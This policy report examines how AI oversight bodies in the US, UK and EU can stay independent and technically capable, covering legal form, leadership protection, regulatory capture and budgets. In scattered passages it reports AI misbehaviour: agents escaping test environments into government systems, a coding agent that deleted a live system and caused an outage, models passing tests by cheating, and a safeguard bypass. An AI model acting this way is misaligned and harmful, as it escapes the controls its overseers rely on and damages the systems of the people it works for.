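# Keeping AI regulators independent and technically competent

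## What AI oversight bodies do, and what independence and technical capacity mean

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, advises on or regulates artificial intelligence systems. Almost all are new. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and the European Commission followed in January 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that ten other countries now have something like the British body. These bodies mainly work on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Private companies build these models and know a good deal about them that officials can learn only with the company's help or a legal order.

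A regulator is an oversight body with legal power to demand, forbid or penalise. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced models, usually without the power to give orders. The United States and Britain have institutes, while the European Union has a regulator.

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new brief in June 2025, complaining in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had become a cover for censorship and regulation. In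 autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report calls it CAISI throughout. Its tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second task is an odd one for a body that tests the same companies' products.

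Congress has not passed a law authorizing CAISI. The House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September, none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also relies on companies' consent. In November 2026 a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop among the gaps in British arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). By then the government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based, as Smith describes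 in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the OECD's policy entry *EU AI Office* (2026). Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but providers don't need the Commission's approval before launching one.

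| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Parent department | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology at its founding; the science brief has since passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Executive decision; no statute of its own | Executive decision; no statute of its own | Commission decision of 24 January 2024, and the EU AI Act |
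| Can it demand access? | No | No | Yes, with fines behind the demand |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | It cannot withhold a licence, but can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

The last row describes the bodies, not the governments they belong to. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick ordered the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lutnick acted under export-control law, not a power of CAISI's. Lawyers at Mayer Brown called the department's legal theory novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), because the department's earlier opinions had not treated remote use of software as an export. An Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the order.

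### What evaluating a frontier model involves

Evaluators might have to find out whether a model could help a person with little training break into a company's network. They first turn the question into tasks, such as breaking into practice networks with known weaknesses, and give the model the tools an attacker would have. They run the model many times, because it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and then read the records to learn how it got in or where it got stuck. Evaluators learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to try, so developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators test separately whether an outsider could get past the safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.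 Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The hard part of evaluating an AI system is knowing what the result means. For a narrow tool such as a face-matching system, the right answer is fixed in advance, so the evaluator can count errors. Relins and Birks, in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), argue that general-purpose models have no such standard. Their outputs are open-ended, a misleading answer can consist entirely of true sentences, and behaviour that is harmless in one setting may do damage in another. Automated tests can mislead even in programming. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. AISI itself said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance that a system is safe.

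An evaluator has to judge whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because the test was poorly designed, and whether it passed by solving the problem or by cheating. Evaluators also have to keep the model contained. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, have broken out of test environments and got into government systems. The work needs people who understand both how these models behave and how things such as network intrusions or virus cultures work. Few people understand both, and the developers want to hire them too.

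### Technical capacity

Technical capacity is the people, tools, computing power and information a body needs to reach its own judgement about a system. The June order illustrates why the judgement must be the body's own. The government told Anthropic it knew of a way round the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could find too, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026). Another American company had reportedly raised the complaint with officials. A government that could not settle such a question itself would have to take the word of one firm or the other.

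People come first among the four parts because they build or choose the others. Tools are the practice environments, the task sets, and the software that runs a model through them and records what it does. AISI's tools are good enough that non-profits around the world have adopted them. Computing power matters because every repeated run costs money, and a body that tests on the developer's machines can test only as much as the developer allows.

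Information is the hardest part of technical capacity for a government to buy. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how an outsider might detect an AI system that has slipped out of human control. They concluded that many of the most telling traces, such as internal logs and records of what a model does in use, are proprietary. They also found a gap between tests before release and behaviour afterwards. In one incident they describe, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the quickest solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. Even a careful laboratory test of the model might well have missed this behaviour.

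An oversight body can lose access to models while keeping its staff and tools. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI, which still had its staff and tools, wrote that month that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced on October 12 that the institute was testing the latest generation of models again, but he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while it relied on other people's technology, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

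### Independent of whom?

An oversight body is independent of a particular party with respect to a particular decision, and calling it independent means little without specifying both. For example, evaluators may be free to choose their tests but have no say over whether the results are published.

Independence for an AI oversight body means independence from both the firms it regulates and the government of the day. A body is independent of the firms if it can reach and state a conclusion that a developer dislikes without losing something it needs from that developer. An institute that sees models only with companies' consent starts at a disadvantage here, even if every company has so far behaved well. A body is independent of the government if it can reach and state a conclusion that embarrasses the ministers or officials above it.

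In both directions, a body's formal independence, which the law provides, can differ from its actual independence in practice. CAISI has little formal independence, since a cabinet secretary could rename it and rewrite its brief by announcement. In practice its position has been weaker still, although no law changed between April and November 2026. A new director who arrived in April was out within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. By November, former officials were saying that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

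Companies may also put pressure on an oversight body through the government it answers to. Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the tech industry. A body with strict rules on gifts and shareholdings but no protection from its own ministers is therefore only partly protected from companies. In September, AISI faced pressure from a third source, a foreign government.

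An oversight body can be independent but lack technical capacity. Suppose a country founds a Model Inspectorate by statute. Its director serves a fixed term of seven years, no minister may instruct it, and its staff may not own shares in an AI company. It employs thirty lawyers and two engineers. A developer submits a file reporting that its new model gave beginners no useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The developer ran that test with the safeguards on and let each beginner ask only one question. Without any outside pressure, the inspectorate finds no problems with the file, because nobody there thinks to ask about either point.

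Suppose the country had instead put forty evaluators in a ministry's innovation directorate, with their own machines and a copy of the model without safeguards. Within a week they learn that the model does help. They send a summary to the minister's office, which is about to announce the developer's new data centre. The office reduces the summary to a sentence about constructive engagement, and the model goes on sale on the same day as before.

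### Three ways of failing

The inspectorate failed because it could not detect the problem, which the ministry's evaluators found but were not free to report. A body can also identify a danger and warn the public to no effect, because no law lets anyone act on the finding and the developer prefers to ignore it.

A remedy for one of these failures does little for the others. More engineers would not have helped the ministry, and a longer fixed term for the director would not have helped the inspectorate. The failures are also hard to tell apart from outside, as the case of Fable 5 shows. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved the model before its release on June 9. The order came three days later. The testers may have missed the bypass, or they may have found it and had their warning set aside. It is also possible that the testing had worked and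 there was nothing serious to find, as Anthropic maintained. The published accounts are consistent with each of these explanations.

Legal power alone does not fix the third failure either. Under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying them. But if the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under a rule like that, an agency with too few evaluators would miss deadlines and lose its power.

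The later sections cover the decisions that prevent each failure. A body's ability to find problems depends mostly on hiring, keeping experienced people, how far it relies on developers' own tests, and what access it has. Its legal position, ties to industry and treatment of expert advice affect whether it can report what it finds. What happens after it reports depends on whether its findings are published and what powers it has.

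### The case against strong independence

How much risk a country should accept in return for faster research or a stronger economy is not a technical question, but evaluators are unelected, and voters cannot remove an official on a seven-year term who answers it badly. Narayan made a related point in October 2026 about technology developed abroad, saying that if the state cannot control what the country depends on, "neither can the people that it represents," as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The same reasoning applies to expert agencies, because voters control them through ministers, and anything that shields an agency from ministers weakens that control.

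A White House official defended plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a finding is of little use if nobody with authority reads it.

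Experts can also be too cautious. An official who clears a model that then does harm can expect an inquiry, while one who delays a harmless model for six months can expect little criticism, because the people who would have benefited seldom find out. American policymakers take this worry seriously. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers developers a voluntary scheme for early government access of up to 30 days and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, a member of Trump's cabinet issued the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, that order was far too cautious, and no independent expert was responsible for it.

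The democratic objection is strongest on who decides what risk is acceptable and much weaker on who reports what a test found. Elected politicians can set the level of risk, and the MPs' committee put defining "the harms and acceptable risks" first on its list of gaps. Politicians can also override their experts' recommendations without changing the findings. If they do so openly, voters learn what the experts found and who overrode them.

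The two questions can't be fully separated, though, because somebody has to choose what to test. CAISI's brief directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." An elected government is entitled to set priorities like these. But it can also prevent an unwelcome finding by leaving the subject off the list, and a rule against altering reports would not stop it from doing so.

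## Choosing the body's legal position and who controls its leadership

An oversight body's legal position affects how easily a government can keep a subject off the body's list of tests. A minister can redirect a unit inside the ministry with a memo, but redirecting a body created by statute usually requires votes in a legislature, where the argument happens in public. Governments have mostly used four legal forms for these bodies.

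| | Unit inside a ministry | Department of a larger executive | Agency with its own statute | Commission with fixed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | CAISI, AISI | AI Office | Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation | Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Who can dismiss the head? | The minister or senior officials | The executive's leadership, under its staff rules | Usually the minister or the agency's board, on the grounds the statute allows | In Japan the prime minister, on narrow grounds; in the US probably the president, at will |
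| Who can change the mandate? | The minister, by announcement | The executive, within the laws it enforces | The legislature | The legislature |
| Who can cut the budget? | The minister, within the ministry's total | The executive proposes and the legislature approves | The government and legislature, unless fees from firms cover the costs | The government and legislature, with the same exception |
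| Who reviews decisions? | The minister, before anything leaves the building | The executive's political leadership, then the courts | The courts, and the minister where the statute permits | The courts |

Courts matter less for a body that only tests, because its reports, unlike fines or bans, bind nobody and so give companies no binding decision to appeal. The more important review happens inside the department, where an official can ask for a softer summary before anyone outside has seen the original report.

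A statute also gives a body's funding only limited protection. An American law can authorize a sum, but Congress decides separately each year how much to appropriate, and it can appropriate less.

### Promotion and policing under one roof

Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. By June, the government's report on the crisis had raised the need to review how Japan regulated the industry, and the ruling party wanted to separate NISA from the ministry, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011).

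Japan's parliament then chartered its own independent commission, the first in its history. The ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. They described the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), as regulatory capture, a term for when a regulator's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of the firms it regulates and away from the public's.

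The commission's report, NAIIC (2012), traced the capture to particular decisions. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the regulators did not require it to. After the September 2001 attacks, the American nuclear regulator had ordered plants to prepare to lose large parts of a site. NISA knew about those measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The commissioners thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

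These failures could have happened without anyone at the ministry telling NISA to ignore safety problems. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry during their careers, and ordering expensive work to strengthen a plant would have contradicted what their colleagues were telling the towns around it.

A government advisory committee drew up seven principles for reform, starting with the separation of regulation from promotion, in a plan that the Nuclear Regulation Authority has published. The committee planned an agency under the environment minister, with a panel approved by parliament to monitor its independence. Parliament went further and made the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, a commission that takes its own decisions, though it is attached to the environment ministry. Its five members serve five-year terms with parliament's approval.

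The authority has since used its freedom to refuse a reactor restart. In November 2024 it blocked Tsuruga 2 because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first refusal under the rules written after the accident. A commission also makes disagreement visible, while a single director's doubts might never become public. When the authority voted in 2023 on rules that would let reactors run for more than 60 years, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, one of the commissioners, voted no.

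Separation also had a drawback. The new authority met with operators in public, reasoning that nobody could say anything peculiar in front of an audience. A ten-year review of the accident by the International House of Japan (2026) found that operators, having lost the public's trust, could hardly ask for a rule change in that setting, even when the change would have been more efficient. The reviewers called the result "homework" regulation, in which the authority sets demands and the operators hand in their answers. That is a loss when firms know things the regulator does not, as AI developers do. Keeping records of technical meetings and publishing them later might restore some frankness.

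The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, was in a similar position to NISA. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and policed drilling safety. In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission that President Obama appointed concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had come to dominate the agency's other aims. The royalties came to billions of dollars a year and were popular with both parties in Congress, while nobody could identify a blowout that an inspector had prevented.

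The Interior Department split the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The commission had wanted to go further, recommending a safety agency within the department led by a technically qualified director whose fixed term would run across presidential administrations.

Both cases come from inquiries into disasters, so they are poor evidence of how often combined agencies fail, because agencies that avoid disasters don't get such inquiries. The Minerals Management Service also had too few inspectors and too little expertise in deepwater drilling, and separation alone would not have fixed that. The Fukushima commissioners warned that changing names and replacing people would not fix the underlying problem. The two cases do show why a combined agency can fail. Its head answers to someone who gets credit for growth and revenue this year and may be out of office when an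 accident happens.

CAISI fits part of this pattern. Its parent department, the U.S. Department of Commerce, announced in June 2025 that CAISI would be the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the American government and would help secure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI collects no money from AI companies, so it lacks the motive that distorted the Minerals Management Service. But it also compares American models with foreign rivals, and the department wants the American ones to win. That makes it harder for CAISI to report a dangerous flaw in an American model than the same flaw in a Chinese one.

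### Protecting the head from dismissal

A fixed term protects the head of a body only if nobody can end it early. American law allowed that protection for about ninety years. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could bar presidents from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Congress gave members of dozens of other commissions similar protection.

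In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, and that the FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He concluded that the president must be able to remove its commissioners, because otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for the commissioners' actions.

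The majority also doubted that protection from removal produces neutral expertise. It thought an agency freed from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal, and that the ruling upset a practice going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI body would lack.

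The Model Inspectorate imagined earlier, whose director served seven years and took no instructions from ministers, would probably be unconstitutional in the United States if it could give companies orders. It might survive if it could only test models. The justices left open the possibility that the rule doesn't cover an agency with no executive power. They described executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and an institute that tests models by agreement and publishes the results does not obviously do that. The Court declined to say where the boundary lies, so this remains uncertain. If the argument holds, Congress can protect the head of an AI body from dismissal or give the body power over developers, but probably not both.

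Who appoints a body's head may also affect whether Congress can protect that person from dismissal. The Secretary of Commerce, not the president, appoints CAISI's director. In American law, officials who have some executive authority but work under a superior are called "inferior officers." Older rulings let Congress limit the grounds for dismissing some inferior officers appointed by department heads. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* did not settle whether those rulings survive, or whether a president may fire such officials directly. A clause protecting CAISI's director from dismissal by the secretary might therefore be struck down, though it may still be worth the risk.

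Congress can also protect the agency through procedural rules. It could require the Senate to confirm the agency's head. For a commission, it could set a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present) or require a supermajority vote, so that the president's party could not act without at least one member from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act.

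When an agency cannot act, the harm depends on what can happen without its approval. A nuclear plant cannot start without a licence, so if the licensing commission lacks a quorum, the plant stays off. An AI developer in the United States can generally release a model without anyone's approval. A president who wanted to silence an AI commission could fire enough members to break its quorum, and developers would still release their models on schedule. Quorums and supermajorities suit a body that grants permission, but in a body that issues warnings they mostly give people more ways to block a warning.

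The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how far a White House could go even before the ruling. Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its five commissioners the same protection from removal as the FTC's. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, although the protection was still law. E&E News reported in July that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, had told senior staff to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defense departments had already tested.

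Trump's complaint about the NRC had some basis. His May order said that only two of the reactors the commission had authorized since 1978 had gone into commercial operation, and a bipartisan majority in Congress had passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing. Congress got the faster regulator it wanted by openly changing the commission's mandate, without firing anybody.

### Whether legal protection changes behaviour

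Political scientists have tried to measure what legal protection is worth, which may seem very little if a president can fire a protected commissioner anyway. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, built an index that scores a regulator's formal independence from 0 to 1. It covers the head's and board's terms of office, the agency's obligations to government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. A regulator scores higher if its head has a long term and cannot be dismissed for policy reasons than if its head serves at a minister's discretion.

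In a later comparison of 17 countries and seven sectors, *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Gilardi found that governments gave more independence to economic regulators, such as those for telecoms and electricity, than to those that protect health or the environment. He argued that governments did this to make their commitments credible to investors. A company that builds a power station needs to believe that the next government won't force its prices down, and an independent regulator makes that easier to believe. No equally obvious group of investors is asking for independent AI oversight, so a government will have to want it for the public's sake, which has historically been a weaker motive.

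*Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) used data on 175 regulators worldwide to test which legal provisions go together, as they should if they all reflect the same underlying trait. Two items common in independence indexes, the method of appointing the agency's executives and the range of its powers, failed this test. A designer can therefore put great effort into deciding who picks the head without making the body much more independent.

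Studies conflict on whether giving regulators legal independence makes them independent in practice. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) found that regulators with more formal independence tended to have more actual independence. *De Facto Independence After Delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) studied 16 European regulators in more detail and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 senior appointments in 16 Western European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more formal independence.

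Ministers' incentives could explain the last, counterintuitive result. Ministers have more reason to appoint an ally when they must keep the head for seven years than when they can replace the head next year. A fixed term therefore protects the head from punishment for an unwelcome finding, but does little to stop ministers from choosing someone unlikely to produce one. All three studies of practice are also correlational, and countries that write strong protections into law may be ones where ministers would have interfered little anyway.

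Who runs the body matters, as well as who can fire them. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the scores, from 0 to 100, that George W. Bush's budget office gave hundreds of federal programmes for their design, planning, management and results. Programmes under political appointees scored lower than those under career managers, even after Lewis controlled for differences between the programmes. The appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, but neither was linked to better scores, whereas experience in the same bureau and longer time in the job were.

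A White House office gave the scores, and any favouritism there would more likely have helped the president's appointees, so biased scoring probably does not explain the gap. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. No AI evaluation body had existed for ten years by 2026, so nobody had ten years' experience of running one. The finding on time in the job probably does apply, since a director needs months just to learn which developers' assurances have proved reliable.

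### CAISI without a statute

CAISI's leaders have had little time in the job. Collin Burns lasted only days as director in April 2026 before the White House forced him out over past work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned after three months. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department would name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but it had not done so by early November. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who became director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, on June 30, has been running both.

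The other changes were just as easy to make. In late September Trump signed an order for agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI's latest name uses the new term. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI.

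Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that these appointments turn decisions about model safety into national security matters that the executive settles in secret and at its own discretion. Consumer protection, privacy and civil rights suffer as a result, he told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The article's account of the informal reporting line comes from two former officials who declined to be named.

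A technical body can benefit from being close to political leaders. AISI grew out of a taskforce that Britain set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, which helped it hire quickly and get AI companies to listen. In the United States, CAISI has a potential ally in Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

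The British taskforce benefited from a prime minister who was about to host an international summit on AI safety and wanted it to succeed. A direct line to a leader who would rather not hear about risks gives that leader an early chance to stop a finding. The line itself is less of a danger than informal use of it, which leaves no record of what staff reported or what anyone asked them to drop. If CAISI's director sent written findings to the White House and the relevant committees of Congress on the same day, officials would have the information and could not quietly change it.

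### What H.R. 9363 would change

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, in June 2026 to establish CAISI in law. According to MeriTalk, he argues that it is unhealthy for each new administration to start a new agency and that the work needs a long-term mission. The House Science Committee adopted a substitute text with what it called conforming and technical changes, then voted unanimously for the bill.

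The bill would keep the body inside NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text from just before the bill's introduction (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) lists duties that include testing frontier models, under voluntary agreements, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It rules out any power to regulate or enforce. One way to judge the bill is to consider how it would have affected the events of 2025 and 2026.

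| What happened | What the June text of H.R. 9363 would do about it |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Secretary renamed the body and rewrote its brief | Congress would fix the name and the main duties, though the director could still choose what to emphasise |
| Two directors left within about three months | Nothing: the secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
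| The post stayed empty for months | The secretary would have three months to appoint the first director, with no deadline for later vacancies |
| Staff began reporting informally to the White House | Nothing to forbid it; the director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office |
| CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations | Nothing: publication would be at the director's discretion |

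The bill does more to protect the organisation than the people in it, but that protection is still useful. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish CAISI by announcement or drop biological weapons from its duties, and the required annual report would give two congressional committees a regular chance to ask questions. The direct channel to the National Security Council is also a good idea, because the director could use it to report bad news that the Commerce Department preferred not to pass on. A matching channel to Congress would improve the bill.

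Other provisions pull the body closer to industry. The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standards. No government, federal or local, could use information a company shared with the center to regulate that company's related activities. Companies will share more on those terms, but if the center learned from a developer's files that a model was dangerous, a regulator would have to find its own evidence before acting.

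The law would also expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in the next few months, it would lapse during the next president's term, and a president who disliked CAISI could veto a renewal. CAISI would then exist only as long as the secretary wanted it, as it does now.

According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that Congress might combine his AI bills for a vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. The unanimous committee vote suggests that the idea will survive the change of party, and supporters could strengthen it in a new draft.

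The easiest addition would be a rule that the secretary must give Congress written reasons before dismissing the director. The experience of inspectors general, who audit federal departments, suggests it would probably offer only modest protection. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Such a rule makes a dismissal more embarrassing, which may be about as much protection as a statute can now reliably give the head of an American agency that gives orders.

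### The British and European positions

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, did not need a vote in Parliament when he renamed it in February 2025 and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Although he had said a few months earlier that the government would make the institute an arm's-length body (in Britain, one that ministers fund and oversee but do not run day to day), it still has no statute.

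AISI has nonetheless had a calmer time than CAISI, partly because of the British civil service. Officials there stay in post when governments change, and the law requires departments to recruit them on merit, so a minister cannot simply install an ally as director. These rules protect all civil servants, and they give AISI some independence in practice that its own legal position does not provide, but they do not protect its mandate, budget or freedom to publish.

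The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The European treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a national minister who wants to shield a local AI company has no direct authority over the Office. The Office is less independent of the Commission itself, because its staff prepare decisions for which the Commission is responsible. The commissioners also negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, so they would have to weigh the safety reasons for a large fine on one of those developers against the trade problems it would cause.

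The Office both enforces the AI Act and promotes AI, with units that fund European AI research and encourage companies to adopt the technology. Japan abandoned a similar arrangement for nuclear power after Fukushima. The conflict is limited for now because most frontier models come from outside Europe, so the companies the Commission polices are mainly not the ones it promotes. It will grow if a European developer reaches the frontier.

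European law partly explains why the Office is not a separate agency. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the Commission can hand to outside bodies, and deciding whether a model poses a serious risk to the public involves a lot of it. Later rulings have loosened the limit, so a separate agency with carefully defined powers might be possible, but it would need new legislation. In the meantime, the Court is the main outside check. A developer can challenge a fine there, and the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it.

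The AI Act gives the enforcement powers that the Office exercises to the Commission, so the powers would remain even if the Office were abolished. The Commission could reorganise the Office or replace its head, but it would still have a legal duty to enforce the rules until the European Parliament and the member states changed them.

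## Hiring and paying people who can evaluate AI models

The European Commission must enforce the AI Act, and to do so it needs staff who can tell whether a developer's account of a model is right. CAISI and AISI want to hire the same people, and AI companies pay such people far more than any government does. The three bodies began hiring with very different budgets.

### Budgets and headcounts

| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
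|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | €46.5 million in early funding (about $55 million) |
| All staff | Probably fewer than 80 | About 250 (August 2025) | 145 (July 2026) |
| Technical staff | Unclear | About 90 (August 2025), since then more than 100 | Most of an AI safety unit of about 38 (July 2026) |

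FedScoop reported in July 2026 that CAISI's appropriation had stayed at $10 million for three years running. CAISI also has a loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted half of that loan when it put CAISI's working budget at about $15 million in a 2026 costing. Published comparisons with Britain's AISI differ because of the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while an Associated Press report from November 2026, which left out the loan, put it at about eight times.

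The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. According to Transformer, a House spending ceiling of $20 million was also an obstacle.

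The £66 million a year is the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own figure. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice what AISI now gets in a year, but AFP didn't say over what period it would be spent, so it can't simply be added to the yearly figure.

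Published counts of AISI's staff range from about 100 to about 250. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at about 250 in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. According to AISI's website, it has more than 100 technical staff, and the site lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times's May 2026 figure of "roughly 100 employees" almost certainly counted only the technical staff.

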